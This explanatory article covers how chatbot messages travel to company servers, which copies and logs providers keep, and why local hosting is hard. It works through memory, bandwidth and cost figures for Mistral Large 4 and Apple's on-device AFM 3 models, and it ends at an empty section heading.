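# Cloud-hosted and on-device language models: why chatbots run on company servers and who controls the logs

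## How a chatbot answers a message and where the record is kept

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is an app or web page that uses a language model. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is often a word or part of a word. The predictions depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A commercial model has billions of parameters, and sometimes trillions. Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference.

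Most people use chatbots that run on a company's servers, so the company receives every message. It usually also keeps a log, a stored record of what the user sent and what the model replied, with data such as the time and the account. The company must receive a message to answer it on its own servers, but it can answer without keeping a record, and some services do. A model's size may therefore explain why messages go to a data center, but not why copies are still there a year later.

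### From keyboard to reply

Few companies publish the route a message takes through their systems. Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, does so for its chatbot, Lumo. Proton is describing its own product, and Lumo has more protection than most chatbots. But the basic stages are ordinary, and they match the generic route in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), an expert report published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's body of privacy regulators.

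First the app encrypts the message with TLS, the standard protection for web addresses that start with "https". TLS hides the content from the user's internet provider and the other networks along the way. When the message reaches the company, a server decrypts it and passes it through load balancers, application servers and queues to the machine that runs the model. Sometimes a contractor does the decryption. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests that developers send to its US and European regional addresses. Proton's chatbot Lumo adds a second layer of encryption inside TLS. Proton's intermediate machines forward data they cannot read, and the model server, which alone holds the key, decrypts it.

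The model usually receives much more text than the user typed. It keeps no memory of earlier turns, so something has to supply them again. Lumo's app, for example, resends the whole conversation with each new message. The provider also adds instructions on how the assistant should behave, which the user normally doesn't see. The input may also include notes about the user from past sessions. One version of Claude's desktop app for organizations stores these notes as files on the user's computer, but whatever Claude reads from them goes to the inference provider with the rest of the conversation.

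Providers also check inputs and outputs, often with a classifier, a model that scores text or images for a category such as threats of violence. For instance, when developers submit images and files, OpenAI scans them for child sexual abuse material.

Inference has two stages, which *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls prefill and decoding. In prefill, the software splits the assembled text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes them all through the model, which produces the first token of the reply. In decoding, the model takes that token as input and predicts the next one, repeating the process until it produces an end token or reaches a length limit. The server stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new token. Most services send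 tokens as the model produces them, which is why replies appear on the screen gradually.

Saving the exchange is a separate step that happens after the model has finished its reply. In Lumo, the user's app does this without the model server. It encrypts both messages with keys that only the user's password can unlock, then uploads the encrypted messages to Proton for storage. Most large chatbots save the conversation to the user's account in a form the company can read.

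### Why the server needs readable text

TLS is encryption in transit, which protects a message from everyone between the user and the company. End-to-end encryption protects it from the company too. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference using messaging apps, where every message passes through the platform on its way to the recipient. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles the message so that only a secret key on the recipient's device can unscramble it. The platform carries the scrambled version but has no key, so the message can't be read by its employees, a hacker who breaks in, or a government that asks for the data. Nobody except the sender and recipient can learn even the first letter of the message.

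With a chatbot, the recipient is a program on the company's server. If that program received only encrypted text, Knodel and colleagues point out, it could extract no meaningful information and give no useful answer. This follows from the definition of secure encryption, so a more capable model wouldn't help. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Proton cites experiments in which a reply took more than a day. Special hardware, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, can also shield the readable text from the server's operator, but the text is still readable inside that hardware.

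The phrase "end-to-end encrypted" therefore deserves some suspicion when it describes a chatbot. The EDPB report advises providers to use end-to-end encryption for all transmissions, but it warns in a later row of the same table that providers can log what users write. These statements are compatible only if the report uses "end-to-end" to mean encryption in transit. Proton chose the name "user-to-Lumo encryption" to avoid this misunderstanding.

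Another kind, encryption at rest, covers data on the company's disks. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises it for business data and says business customers can control their own keys. Where the company holds the keys, encryption at rest protects the data if a disk is stolen, but the company can still read the data, and a court can still order it to.

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was "very serious" about encrypting chats but had no timeline, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). That November, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) listed encryption on the user's own device among its long-term plans, to make chats inaccessible even to OpenAI. Because the model needs readable text, such a feature would presumably have to cover only the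 saved history or rely on shielded hardware.

End-to-end encryption also doesn't protect messages once they are decrypted on a user's device. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and summarize a Mac user's Apple Messages. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reported the dispute that followed. The user must install the plugin and grant it broad permissions, but the other people in the conversations get no notice. Paul Walsh, a security expert, compared it to spyware. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thought the word too strong, because the feature is off until the user turns it on, but agreed that users lose many of the benefits of encryption. OpenAI answered that the content stays on the Mac by default, which is a claim about where it is stored. ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers, so the text of a thread still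 has to go there to be summarized.

### The copies that may remain

The most familiar copy of a conversation is the visible chat history, which users can open and delete from. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already unlinked the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for Claude. ChatGPT may also save an attached file separately, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy.

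Abuse-monitoring logs are harder to notice because they aren't part of the history a user scrolls through. In the service that OpenAI sells to developers, these logs may contain prompts, replies and the scores that classifiers gave them. OpenAI uses them to enforce its rules and by default keeps them for up to 30 days. In the ordinary ChatGPT app, "temporary" chats never appear in the history, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for a time for safety purposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists similar modes at Google and Anthropic, and its *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* advises readers not to think of them as private.

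If a person at the company has reviewed a conversation, there may be another copy. Google stated in March 2025 that it keeps reviewed Gemini chats separate from the user's account for up to three years, and that deleting one's activity does not remove them. Terms.Law, a legal website, described the same rule in September 2026. Users cannot delete these copies from the settings page.

After a business customer's saved file is removed from ChatGPT, OpenAI's backups may hold it for up to 30 more days, during which the customer can't access it.

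Chatbot companies also collect analytics. OpenAI classes usage statistics, billing records and account details as "system data", which it defines as excluding the content of messages. Google collects the user's general location and subscription details alongside Gemini chats. It also turns chats into anonymized data for improving its services, and says the activity settings don't control this.

Another company may also hold part of the conversation. An assistant that searches the web or calls a connected service has to send data to that service, and OpenAI warns developers that the outside company's retention policy then applies. Deleting the chat in ChatGPT does not delete that company's copy. OpenAI also keeps material from a connected app in the chats that used it, even after the user disconnects the app, until the user deletes those chats.

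Finally, a court can order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, which lawyers call a legal hold. When this happened in the *New York Times* lawsuit, OpenAI moved the affected chats to a separate system and said that only a small legal and security team could access them. Users cannot see or delete such copies.

### Where the model can run

Inference can happen on the user's own phone or computer, on a server that the user or an employer controls, or in the provider's cloud. The first two options require access to the model's parameters. Some phones and computers come with a small on-device model. Otherwise the user needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude do not release the parameters of their main models, so those models run only where the developers allow it.

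Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run downloaded models at home. EFF considers this the most private way to use AI in general, though it takes some technical skill and a fairly modern computer. In *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, Olejnik recommends a middle option for organizations that aren't allowed to send data out, which is to run the model in their own data center. The model is then local for the employer, but employees are still using someone else's server, and the employer can log whatever it chooses. The largest models run in the cloud because they need far more memory and computing power than a personal device has.

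Many phones handle simple requests on the device and send harder ones to remote servers. EFF suggests a crude test of whether a feature runs locally, switching off the internet connection to see if it still works. Even a local model that passes this test will send search terms to a search company once the connection is back, if it can search the web.

The place where inference runs also does not determine where the record is kept. The version of Claude's desktop app that Anthropic offers to organizations keeps conversations on the user's device but sends inference to a remote provider. It also writes the full text of most sessions to an unencrypted file on that device, and no setting turns this off. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks, can operate on files and programs on the user's own computer. When the tool launched in July 2026, OpenAI wrote that desktop threads "remain on that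 computer", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted and called an unsuccessful attempt to clarify (Willison 2026). OpenAI later wrote on a help page that messages may be stored in the cloud even when the work runs locally.

### Answering without keeping

Some companies run language models on servers that keep no log, which shows that a server can work without one. Proton's *Lumo privacy* describes erasing each exchange from the model's servers after the reply. OpenAI sells a similar arrangement to eligible developers. According to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it does not retain their prompts or replies once it has processed a request. Some of the same models run in ChatGPT, which saves conversations by default. For its business customers, Google can keep Gemini app conversations for up to 36 months, but it discards prompts and replies in Gemini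 Notebook when the session ends.

Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and OpenAI may still keep some data under it. It may store the key-value cache, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours to answer follow-up requests faster, though this is far less than keeping a searchable archive. It also keeps any image that its scan flags as possible child abuse material. Outsiders mostly have to take a provider's word for what it deletes. Olejnik makes the same complaint about promises not to train on user data.

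Inference doesn't require an archive of conversations, so companies keep one for other reasons. Knodel and colleagues list four uses for the data that assistants collect, which are letting a user resume an old conversation, tailoring the service to that user, studying usage across many users, and training the model further. Abuse-monitoring logs have a separate purpose, which is enforcement. A classifier can check a single message without keeping any data, and OpenAI says its checks for zero-retention customers have worked this way. OpenAI argues for going further because some misuse is visible only across several interactions, such as when someone repeatedly probes the safeguards or spreads a plan over many accounts. This is a serious reason to keep some data for a while, but it leaves open who should hold it. In August 2026, OpenAI began previewing a system that looks for such patterns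 in records that stay on the customer's infrastructure.

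## Mistral Large 4: free to download, too large for most computers

On October 29, 2026, the French company Mistral published the weights of its largest language model, Mistral Large 4. Anyone can download them, unlike the weights of the main models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but the hardware needed to run Large 4 at home is too expensive for most people.

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, accepts text and images, and can take in about a million tokens at once. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) ranks it as the strongest open-weight model from outside China, behind the leading Chinese ones and the best closed models. In a blind comparison of coding answers published by Mistral, graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 on 78% of prompts. Developers of closed models don't disclose their sizes, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites reports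 that the largest approach or exceed a trillion parameters, so Large 4 is probably a fair stand-in for the largest closed models.

### Fitting the weights into memory

A chip can generate text quickly only if the model's weights are in memory it can read quickly. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. A trillion parameters therefore take 2,000 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits.

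The real files are slightly larger. According to Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026), a technology blog guide, Mistral's main release stores 8 bits per parameter and takes 1,060 GB. The 4-bit version takes 610 GB, more than half the size of the main release, because some layers keep 8 bits and the compressed layers need extra numbers to scale their values.

A good phone has 8 to 16 GB of memory and a typical laptop 16 to 32 GB, so even the 4-bit version is about 19 times too big for the laptop. A large enough storage drive could hold the file, but drives are far slower than memory, a limit that Apple has tried to work around on its phones. Even a much smaller model, with 70 billion parameters, needs 140 GB at 16 bits, while some of Nvidia's data-center chips have only 80 GB each, as Chen and colleagues point out.

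The smallest machines that can hold any version of Large 4 are expensive desktops. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide from a maker of compression tools, describes a 233 GB version that should fit in 256 GB of memory. An Apple Mac Studio can have that much, as can two linked Nvidia DGX Sparks, small desktop computers for AI work. The larger versions need a server with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

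| Machine | Memory | Version of Large 4 it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8–16 GB | None |
| Typical laptop | 16–32 GB | None |
| Mac Studio or two DGX Sparks | 256 GB | Unsloth's smallest, 233 GB |
| Server with eight Nvidia H200s | 1,128 GB | 8-bit, but only with a second server |
| Server with eight Nvidia B200s | 1,440 GB | 4-bit, 610 GB |
| Server with eight Nvidia B300s | 2,100 GB | 8-bit, 1,060 GB |

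The weights of the 8-bit version would fit on the H200 server, but they would leave only about 4 GB free on each chip, and the server also needs memory for the conversations it is handling. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, have verified that version only across two such servers.

Nvidia launched the DGX Spark in October 2025 at $3,999, so a pair cost about $8,000. Renting an eight-GPU server costs tens of thousands of dollars a month in 2026, according to the blog Digital Matters, whose break-even figures imply about $129 an hour, or $94,000 a month. Prices may not fall soon. The International Energy Agency forecasts that the shortage of the fast memory in AI chips will last through at least the end of 2027, according to Patel and Singh.

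### What compression costs in quality

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds each parameter to the nearest one. It usually does this in small groups, each with its own scaling factor, so that the 16 values cover the group's range. Better methods control where the rounding errors fall. AWQ, which Patel and Singh describe, protects the small share of parameters that affect the output most. GPTQ adjusts for the rounding errors as it goes and reduces parameters to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy.

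Below that the loss grows. Unsloth measured how often its compressed versions of Large 4 gave the highest probability to the same next token as the original. The match rate was 97.8% for a 4-bit version of 605 GB, 95.6% for a 2-bit version of 378 GB and 90.6% for the smallest, which Unsloth labels 1-bit. The smallest version's size works out at an average of about 1.8 bits per parameter, because some parts keep more. At 90.6%, the most likely token differs from the original's about once every 11 tokens. Many of those differences will be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but a wrong digit or variable name can spoil an answer.

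These are the toolmaker's own tests, and they measure agreement with the original model rather than performance on real tasks. Mistral reports no loss of accuracy for its own 4-bit version on the tests it lists. So a company with a suitable server can probably run a model very close to the original Large 4, while someone with an $8,000 pair of desktops gets a noticeably altered copy.

Sources also disagree about how much memory the small versions need. Unsloth gives 310 to 390 GB for the 2-bit versions, while CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) quotes a figure of about 512 GB of Apple memory from a guide by Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights. The figures probably differ because a buyer can't order a Mac with 390 GB and has to take the next size up.

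### The memory a long conversation takes

The weights take the same space however much the user writes, but the key-value cache grows with each token. For every token so far, each layer of the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses to find and draw on earlier text. Patel and Singh give the size for one conversation, at 16 bits per number:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

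The first 2 counts the key and the value, and the last is the two bytes that each number takes. A key-value head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values in a layer. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, which comes to about 330,000 bytes per token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens takes 1.3 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens takes 43 GB. Older designs were much worse. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, and at 128,000 tokens its cache would take 618 GB, well above the 350 GB for its weights. (GPT-3 could not actually accept that much text.)

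Newer models store a compressed summary in place of the full keys and values, which Patel and Singh say cuts the cache roughly tenfold. ApX, a website that catalogs model specifications, lists 61 layers and a summary of 512 numbers for Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3. Its cache therefore takes 61 × 512 × 2 bytes, or about 62,000 bytes, per token, plus a little for each token's position. A conversation at Large 3's limit of 256,000 tokens takes about 16 GB. If Large 4 has the same dimensions, a conversation that fills its million-token limit would take about 65 GB, twice the memory of a well-equipped laptop, not counting the model's weights.

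### Speed for a single user

To produce one token, the chip has to read every parameter that the token uses. Arithmetic is fast by comparison, so for one user the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is active for every token. Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of each layer into blocks called experts and uses only a few at a time. For each token, Large 4 uses 4 of 128 experts, plus one shared expert that is always active. As a result, 49 billion parameters are active per token, or 52 billion including the layers that convert between tokens and numbers. At 4 bits each, 49 billion parameters take about 25 GB.

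Ordinary PC memory can deliver up to 100 GB per second, according to Hardware Corner's hardware guide *Mistral LLM*. If a laptop with that bandwidth could hold Large 4, it would produce at most 4 tokens per second, which is slow but readable for a short answer. But Large 4 by default reasons at length before it replies, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take at least 20 minutes. Nvidia's B200 chip reads about 8,000 GB per second, which allows up to about 330 tokens per second. Eight of them, each reading part of the model at the same time, could in theory reach 2,600, though they lose much of that speed passing results to one another.

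A dense model with as many parameters would be about 21 times slower. The same laptop would take over five seconds per token.

The design saves reading time but doesn't reduce the memory requirement, because any expert may be needed for the next token and all of them have to stay loaded. Apple gives a bandwidth of 819 GB per second for the fastest chip in its 2025 Mac Studio. Unsloth's smallest version of the model reads about 11 GB per token, which sets a ceiling of about 75 tokens per second. Real speeds will be lower, but a hobbyist who can afford the memory will probably find them tolerable.

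### Why sharing a server is cheaper

When a server handles one user, it reads gigabytes of weights, uses each weight once, and then reads them all again for the next token. If 50 people are waiting for replies, the server can read each weight once and use it for all 50, which is called batching. For a dense model, a batch of B users needs the same amount of reading as one user, so the reading per user falls to 1/B of what it would be without batching.

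Adding users to a batch barely slows the chip until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Patel and Singh find that point by dividing a chip's peak arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth. Each second, a B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations and read 8 trillion bytes from memory, or about 560 operations for each byte it reads. Each 8-bit parameter needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The chip is therefore fully busy only when about 280 users share each reading of the parameters, and a single user leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle.

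A mixture of experts complicates this, because different users' tokens need different experts. Suppose each token uses k of E experts, evenly and independently. The chance that one token skips a particular expert is 1 − k/E, and the chance that all B tokens skip it is (1 − k/E)^B. The expected share of experts that the server has to read is then:

share read = 1 − (1 − k/E)^B

Large 4 selects 4 of 128 experts, the same ratio as the 8 of 256 in DeepSeek's V3. Its total and active parameter counts imply that the experts hold about 1,030 billion parameters and that about 17 billion others are read for every batch, regardless of batch size. At 4 bits per parameter, the amount of data read is as follows.

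| Users in the batch | Share of experts read | Weights read per step | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 25 GB | 25 GB |
| 10 | 27% | 149 GB | 15 GB |
| 100 | 96% | 502 GB | 5 GB |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 524 GB | 0.5 GB |

Sharing a server among ten users reduces the reading per person by only 40%, because they mostly need different experts. With a thousand users, the reduction is 98%. A company with millions of customers therefore gets nearly all of the benefit, while a family or small office sharing one machine gets little. By the same reasoning as before, keeping the arithmetic units busy takes a batch of about 9,000 users, because each expert processes only one token in 32.

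In practice, routing is uneven, and tokens on similar subjects tend to go to the same experts. A batch may therefore use fewer experts than the formula predicts, while the popular ones become overloaded.

The key-value cache also limits how far batching can go, because each conversation has its own cache, which the server must read separately. With the dimensions of Large 3, a 5,000-token conversation has a cache of about 0.3 GB. In a batch of 1,000, reading that cache adds more than half as much data per user as each user's share of reading the weights. A server with eight B200s has about 830 GB left after loading the 4-bit version, enough for about 2,600 conversations of that length but only about 50 of 256,000 tokens each. Long conversations are expensive to host because of their large caches as well as the extra processing.

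### DeepSeek's figures from 2025

Few companies publish what serving a model costs them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did in March 2025. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* covers 24 hours of traffic to two models with 671 billion parameters each. The hardware and models are now old, but the account is still useful because it describes a service with real users.

DeepSeek spread the experts for the decoding stage across groups of 144 GPUs in 18 servers, so that each chip held only a few experts and received tokens for them from a very large pool of users. It kept duplicates of the busiest experts to even out the load. Separate servers handled prefill, the stage that processes the user's input. Over the day the system took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion. For 56% of the input it could skip most of the work, because it had already processed the same text and saved the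 key-value cache on disk. (This gives a host a financial reason to keep some data derived from conversations for a while.)

Each decoding server produced about 14,800 tokens per second, and each user received about 20 to 22 per second, so each eight-GPU server was generating roughly 700 replies at once. DeepSeek used 227 servers on average and estimated the day's cost at $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU per hour. That is about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing input. One person renting a whole server at that rate and receiving text at the same speed would have paid over $200 per million tokens.

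The $2 rent is DeepSeek's assumption, and the total leaves out the costs of staff and of training the models. DeepSeek also calculated a theoretical income of $562,027 for the day, but said its actual income was much lower, partly because its app and website were free.

### Idle hours, electricity and batteries

Someone who runs a chatbot on their own computer for an hour a day leaves the hardware unused for 96% of the day, and even during that hour it is often idle while the person reads and types. A hosting company can serve other customers during those gaps. DeepSeek needed 278 servers at its peak and 227 on average, so its fleet was about 82% occupied, and at night it moved spare servers to research and training.

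Electricity is also a problem for the larger machines. Four H100 or H200 GPUs can draw 2,500 watts or more under sustained load, according to *Mistral Medium 3.5 Released*, a guide from the hardware seller VRLA Tech. An eight-GPU server would need at least 5,000 watts for the GPUs alone, while a standard American household circuit supplies about 1,800.

Reading the model's weights would drain a phone's battery. Patel and Singh put the energy for fetching 8 bytes from a separate memory chip at 1,300 to 2,600 trillionths of a joule, hundreds of times more than a typical calculation uses. Reading 25 GB would then take 4 to 8 joules per token, so a 500-token reply would use 4% to 7% of a 15 watt-hour phone battery. Those figures are for older chips, and modern phone memory is more efficient, but the energy still rises in proportion to the bytes read. This favors phone models with only a few billion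 parameters, such as the 1.8 and 3.25 billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemini Nano that Chen and colleagues mention. In a data center, serving 1,000 users in a batch would cut the energy for reading weights to about a fiftieth per user.

### What it costs to host Large 4 in 2026

Mistral sells access to Large 4 on its own servers for $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Digital Matters calculates that, at the output price, a customer who rents an eight-GPU server instead would have to produce about 17,000 tokens per second around the clock to break even. A company that uses the server only 40 hours a week would need to produce over 70,000 tokens per second during those hours.

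The calculation slightly understates the case for self-hosting, because it counts only output and Mistral's customers also pay for input. With DeepSeek's 2025 mix of new input, repeated input and output, the break-even point would fall to roughly 11,000 output tokens per second. That is still more than DeepSeek's average of about 8,600 per server, counting the prefill machines. Newer chips are faster, so a well-run B300 server might reach the break-even point, but it would need thousands of people using it at once.

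Spheron reached a similar conclusion about Mistral's earlier models. It estimated that self-hosting breaks even at between 350 million and 1.6 billion tokens a day, which it considered more than a single cluster of GPUs could process. DeepSeek's decoding servers each produced nearly 1.3 billion tokens a day, so that limit seems too low for a company with DeepSeek's engineers and traffic. Spheron is probably right for almost everyone else, and it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since it makes its money by renting GPUs to people who host models themselves. Both Spheron and Digital Matters recommend self-hosting for control over data and advise against it as a way to save money.

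The cost comparison is similar for hardware at home. Two DGX Sparks cost $8,000 at launch, which would buy 3.8 billion tokens of output from Mistral. At 20 tokens per second, the two machines would need six years of continuous use to generate that many, and they would be running the most heavily compressed version of the model.

Some organizations will pay for control anyway. Dotson (2026) notes in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* that a company can run the model behind its own firewall without exposing sensitive data to outside parties. Maier gives the example of Open Math OS, a workspace for mathematicians built only on open models so that its users keep control of their data. People who use Large 4 through Mistral's servers still send their messages to Mistral, so the public weights don't give them this protection.

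### Why companies would host models anyway

Even if memory became cheap enough for every laptop to hold a trillion-parameter model, most AI companies would still have commercial reasons to keep their models on servers.

One reason developers keep closed models on their own servers is secrecy. The 4-bit version of Large 4 fits on an ordinary external drive, and so would a closed model of similar size. Once a developer has sent the weights to customers' machines, it can't reliably get them back, and a competitor with a copy could offer the same model without paying to train it. Training is expensive. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company had raised roughly $6 billion in three years and that other labs had raised "hundreds of billions" to develop equivalent capabilities.

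Hosting also lets a company charge for each use. Mistral bills by the number of tokens that go in and out, which it couldn't easily do for a model on someone else's computer. It needs only the count for the bill, so it doesn't have to keep the text to charge by use. Mistral's license protects this income even though the company gives its weights away. People may download, modify and use Large 4 commercially for free, but any business that offers the model as a service needs a separate license from Mistral. *Mistral Large 4* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, summarizes these terms.

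Finally, a host can change the model at any time. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the preview in early October and the release of the weights. According to Maier, Mistral has also seen some customers misuse the model for cyberattacks and is adjusting its safeguards in response. Maier points out that people with the weights can remove a model's safety training. A host can also withdraw a model that users prefer. The page on which Mistral (2025) presented Large 3 now lists it as deprecated from October 31, 2026, and directs developers to Large 4. Mistral decides how much longer its servers will offer Large 3, but anyone who downloaded it can keep running it unchanged.

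## Apple's on-device models: what fits on a phone

A phone can only hold a model much smaller than Mistral Large 4. In June 2026 Apple announced two such models for its devices, AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced (AFM stands for Apple Foundation Models). They belong to a family of five that Apple built with Google, and the other three run on servers. Apple says the operating systems that include the two on-device models came out on September 14.

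Core is a dense model, meaning that all 3 billion of its parameters are active for every token. Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, but 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Apple trained the family partly by distillation, which means teaching a model to imitate a larger one. The larger models were versions of Google's Gemini, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*.

### Fitting 20 billion parameters on a phone

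Twenty billion parameters take 10 GB at 4 bits each, a common level of compression. The iPhones that run Core Advanced have 12 GB of memory, so loading the whole model would leave 2 GB for the operating system and open apps. Four billion parameters take only 2 GB.

Apple's weights are probably smaller than that. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, measured Core Advanced's disk reads, memory use and power use on a MacBook Pro. The model file is 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. This fits with *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's report on the previous generation, which describes training a 3-billion-parameter model to work with 2-bit weights.

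| Part of the model | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Core Advanced, all 20 billion parameters | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| Core Advanced, 4 billion active | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| Core Advanced, 1 billion active | 0.5 GB | 0.25 GB |
| Core, all 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |

If the iPhone version is the same size, a 12 GB phone could hold all of it. But the model would take up over 40% of the phone's memory, which other apps also need.

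Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, where a phone also keeps its photos and apps, and copies only part of it into working memory. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model works badly this way because it chooses new experts for every token, and the phone can't read them from flash fast enough.

In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) ran a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The model has 40 layers and uses 8 experts in each, so every token needs 320 experts, about 566 MB in all. The phone produced 2 to 3 tokens per second in short tests and about 2 in longer ones. A reply of 512 tokens took around five minutes, during which the software fetched about 320 GB of expert weights.

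Keeping recently used experts in memory helped only partly. Shams replayed the expert choices from five recorded replies with caches of different sizes, each discarding whichever expert had gone unused the longest. A cache of about 1.1 GB held the needed expert 48% of the time. A cache half that size never did, because it had room for only 303 experts and the model always used at least 312 others before returning to the same one.

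Core Advanced avoids most of this copying by changing experts less often:

1. When a prompt arrives, a small dense network processes it and selects a set of experts.
2. The device copies any of those experts that aren't already in working memory from flash.
3. It joins them to a large set of shared weights that are always active, which makes a small dense model.
4. That model writes the reply. Periodically the selection runs again and the device swaps some experts. Simon observed this about every 32 tokens.

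If the Qwen model in Shams's test could use the same experts for 32 tokens, it would fetch about 18 MB per token instead of 566. But experts chosen for a whole stretch of text will suit some tokens less well than those an ordinary mixture of experts would use. The large shared part presumably limits the loss in quality, but Apple hasn't said how large that loss is.

Apple also sets in advance how many parameters are active for each feature. Speech and dictation, for example, can use 1 billion parameters, so the device has less to load.

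Simon measured the memory saving on a Mac with 48 GB of memory. Two seconds after a long request, Core Advanced and the separate models that screen requests for safety held about 2.1 GB, while an open model of similar size, built the usual way, held about 16 GB. An iPhone may manage the model differently.

### Quality, mostly by Apple's own measure

Most of the published evidence on quality comes from Apple's in-house graders, who compared replies from Core and its 2025 predecessor on truthfulness, presentation and how well they followed instructions. The graders preferred Core on 45.6% of prompts and the older model on 23.3%, and presumably had no preference on the remaining 31%.

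Apple excludes ties from its results for questions about images, and Core won more than 61% of the remaining comparisons. Without ties, its share for text would be 66%.

Apple tested Core Advanced's voice and dictation at the 1-billion setting. Graders rated its voice 4.15 out of 5, against 3.87 for Apple's existing voice. On conversational text, such as a message read aloud, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable. In dictation, graders preferred the new model's overall quality 44.7% of the time and the old system's 17.6%.

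These results compare Apple's models only with other Apple models, so they don't measure the gap between a phone and the best cloud models. The announcement also gives no score for Core Advanced's text output, which matters most for a chatbot. Apple promised benchmarks in a technical report later that summer, but the report doesn't seem to have appeared by early December.

Outside tests are scarce. Simon gave 20 math problems to Core Advanced and to open models on the same Mac, and Apple's model finished last of four. The sample is small, and in its guide, Apple advises developers to avoid using the on-device model for basic math, code and logical reasoning. Apple recommends it for jobs such as summarizing, classifying and refining text. The math result is therefore weak evidence about the work Apple built the model for, but it is a reason to doubt that the model can replace ChatGPT.

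The on-device model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is also too short for a long report. Wombatech's *Foundation Models on Private Cloud Compute* gives its size as about 4,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the server model that Apple offers to app developers.

Siri AI, the assistant Apple introduced with these models, also uses the server models. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a review for the website MacStories, Viticci still considers Apple's models far behind those of the leading American labs and can't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. But Viticci likes the product because it can find information in a person's apps and act on it. For that kind of task, access to the phone's contents may matter more than model size.

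### Speed, heat and battery

Small models can run at a comfortable speed on a phone. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) timed three generations of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Google Pixel 8 Pro. The oldest produced 22.8 tokens per second and scored 17% on a set of grade-school math problems, and the newest produced 17.3 tokens per second and scored 42%.

Those models were uncompressed, so at 16 bits per parameter they read about 1 GB of weights for each token. Core Advanced would read the same amount at its largest setting with 2-bit weights. By the bandwidth formula, about 20 tokens per second is therefore a reasonable guess for it on similar hardware, as long as the device doesn't have to wait for flash.

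A phone slows its chips when it gets too warm, which makes its speed less predictable. In Shams's tests, the iPhone stayed in its normal temperature state through four runs of about five minutes each. Even so, two runs with identical settings differed by more than 10% in duration. Heat cut another series of tests short.

A single reply probably uses little of a phone's battery. Simon's Mac drew about 4.2 watts while the model processed a prompt and 3.8 watts while it generated text. If a phone drew the same, generating text for 30 seconds would use about 0.2% of a 15 watt-hour battery, and doing so continuously would drain it in about four hours. An assistant that answers a few questions a day could easily run on battery power, but a tool that works on a task for hours would be better suited to a server or a plugged-in computer.

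### Which devices run which model

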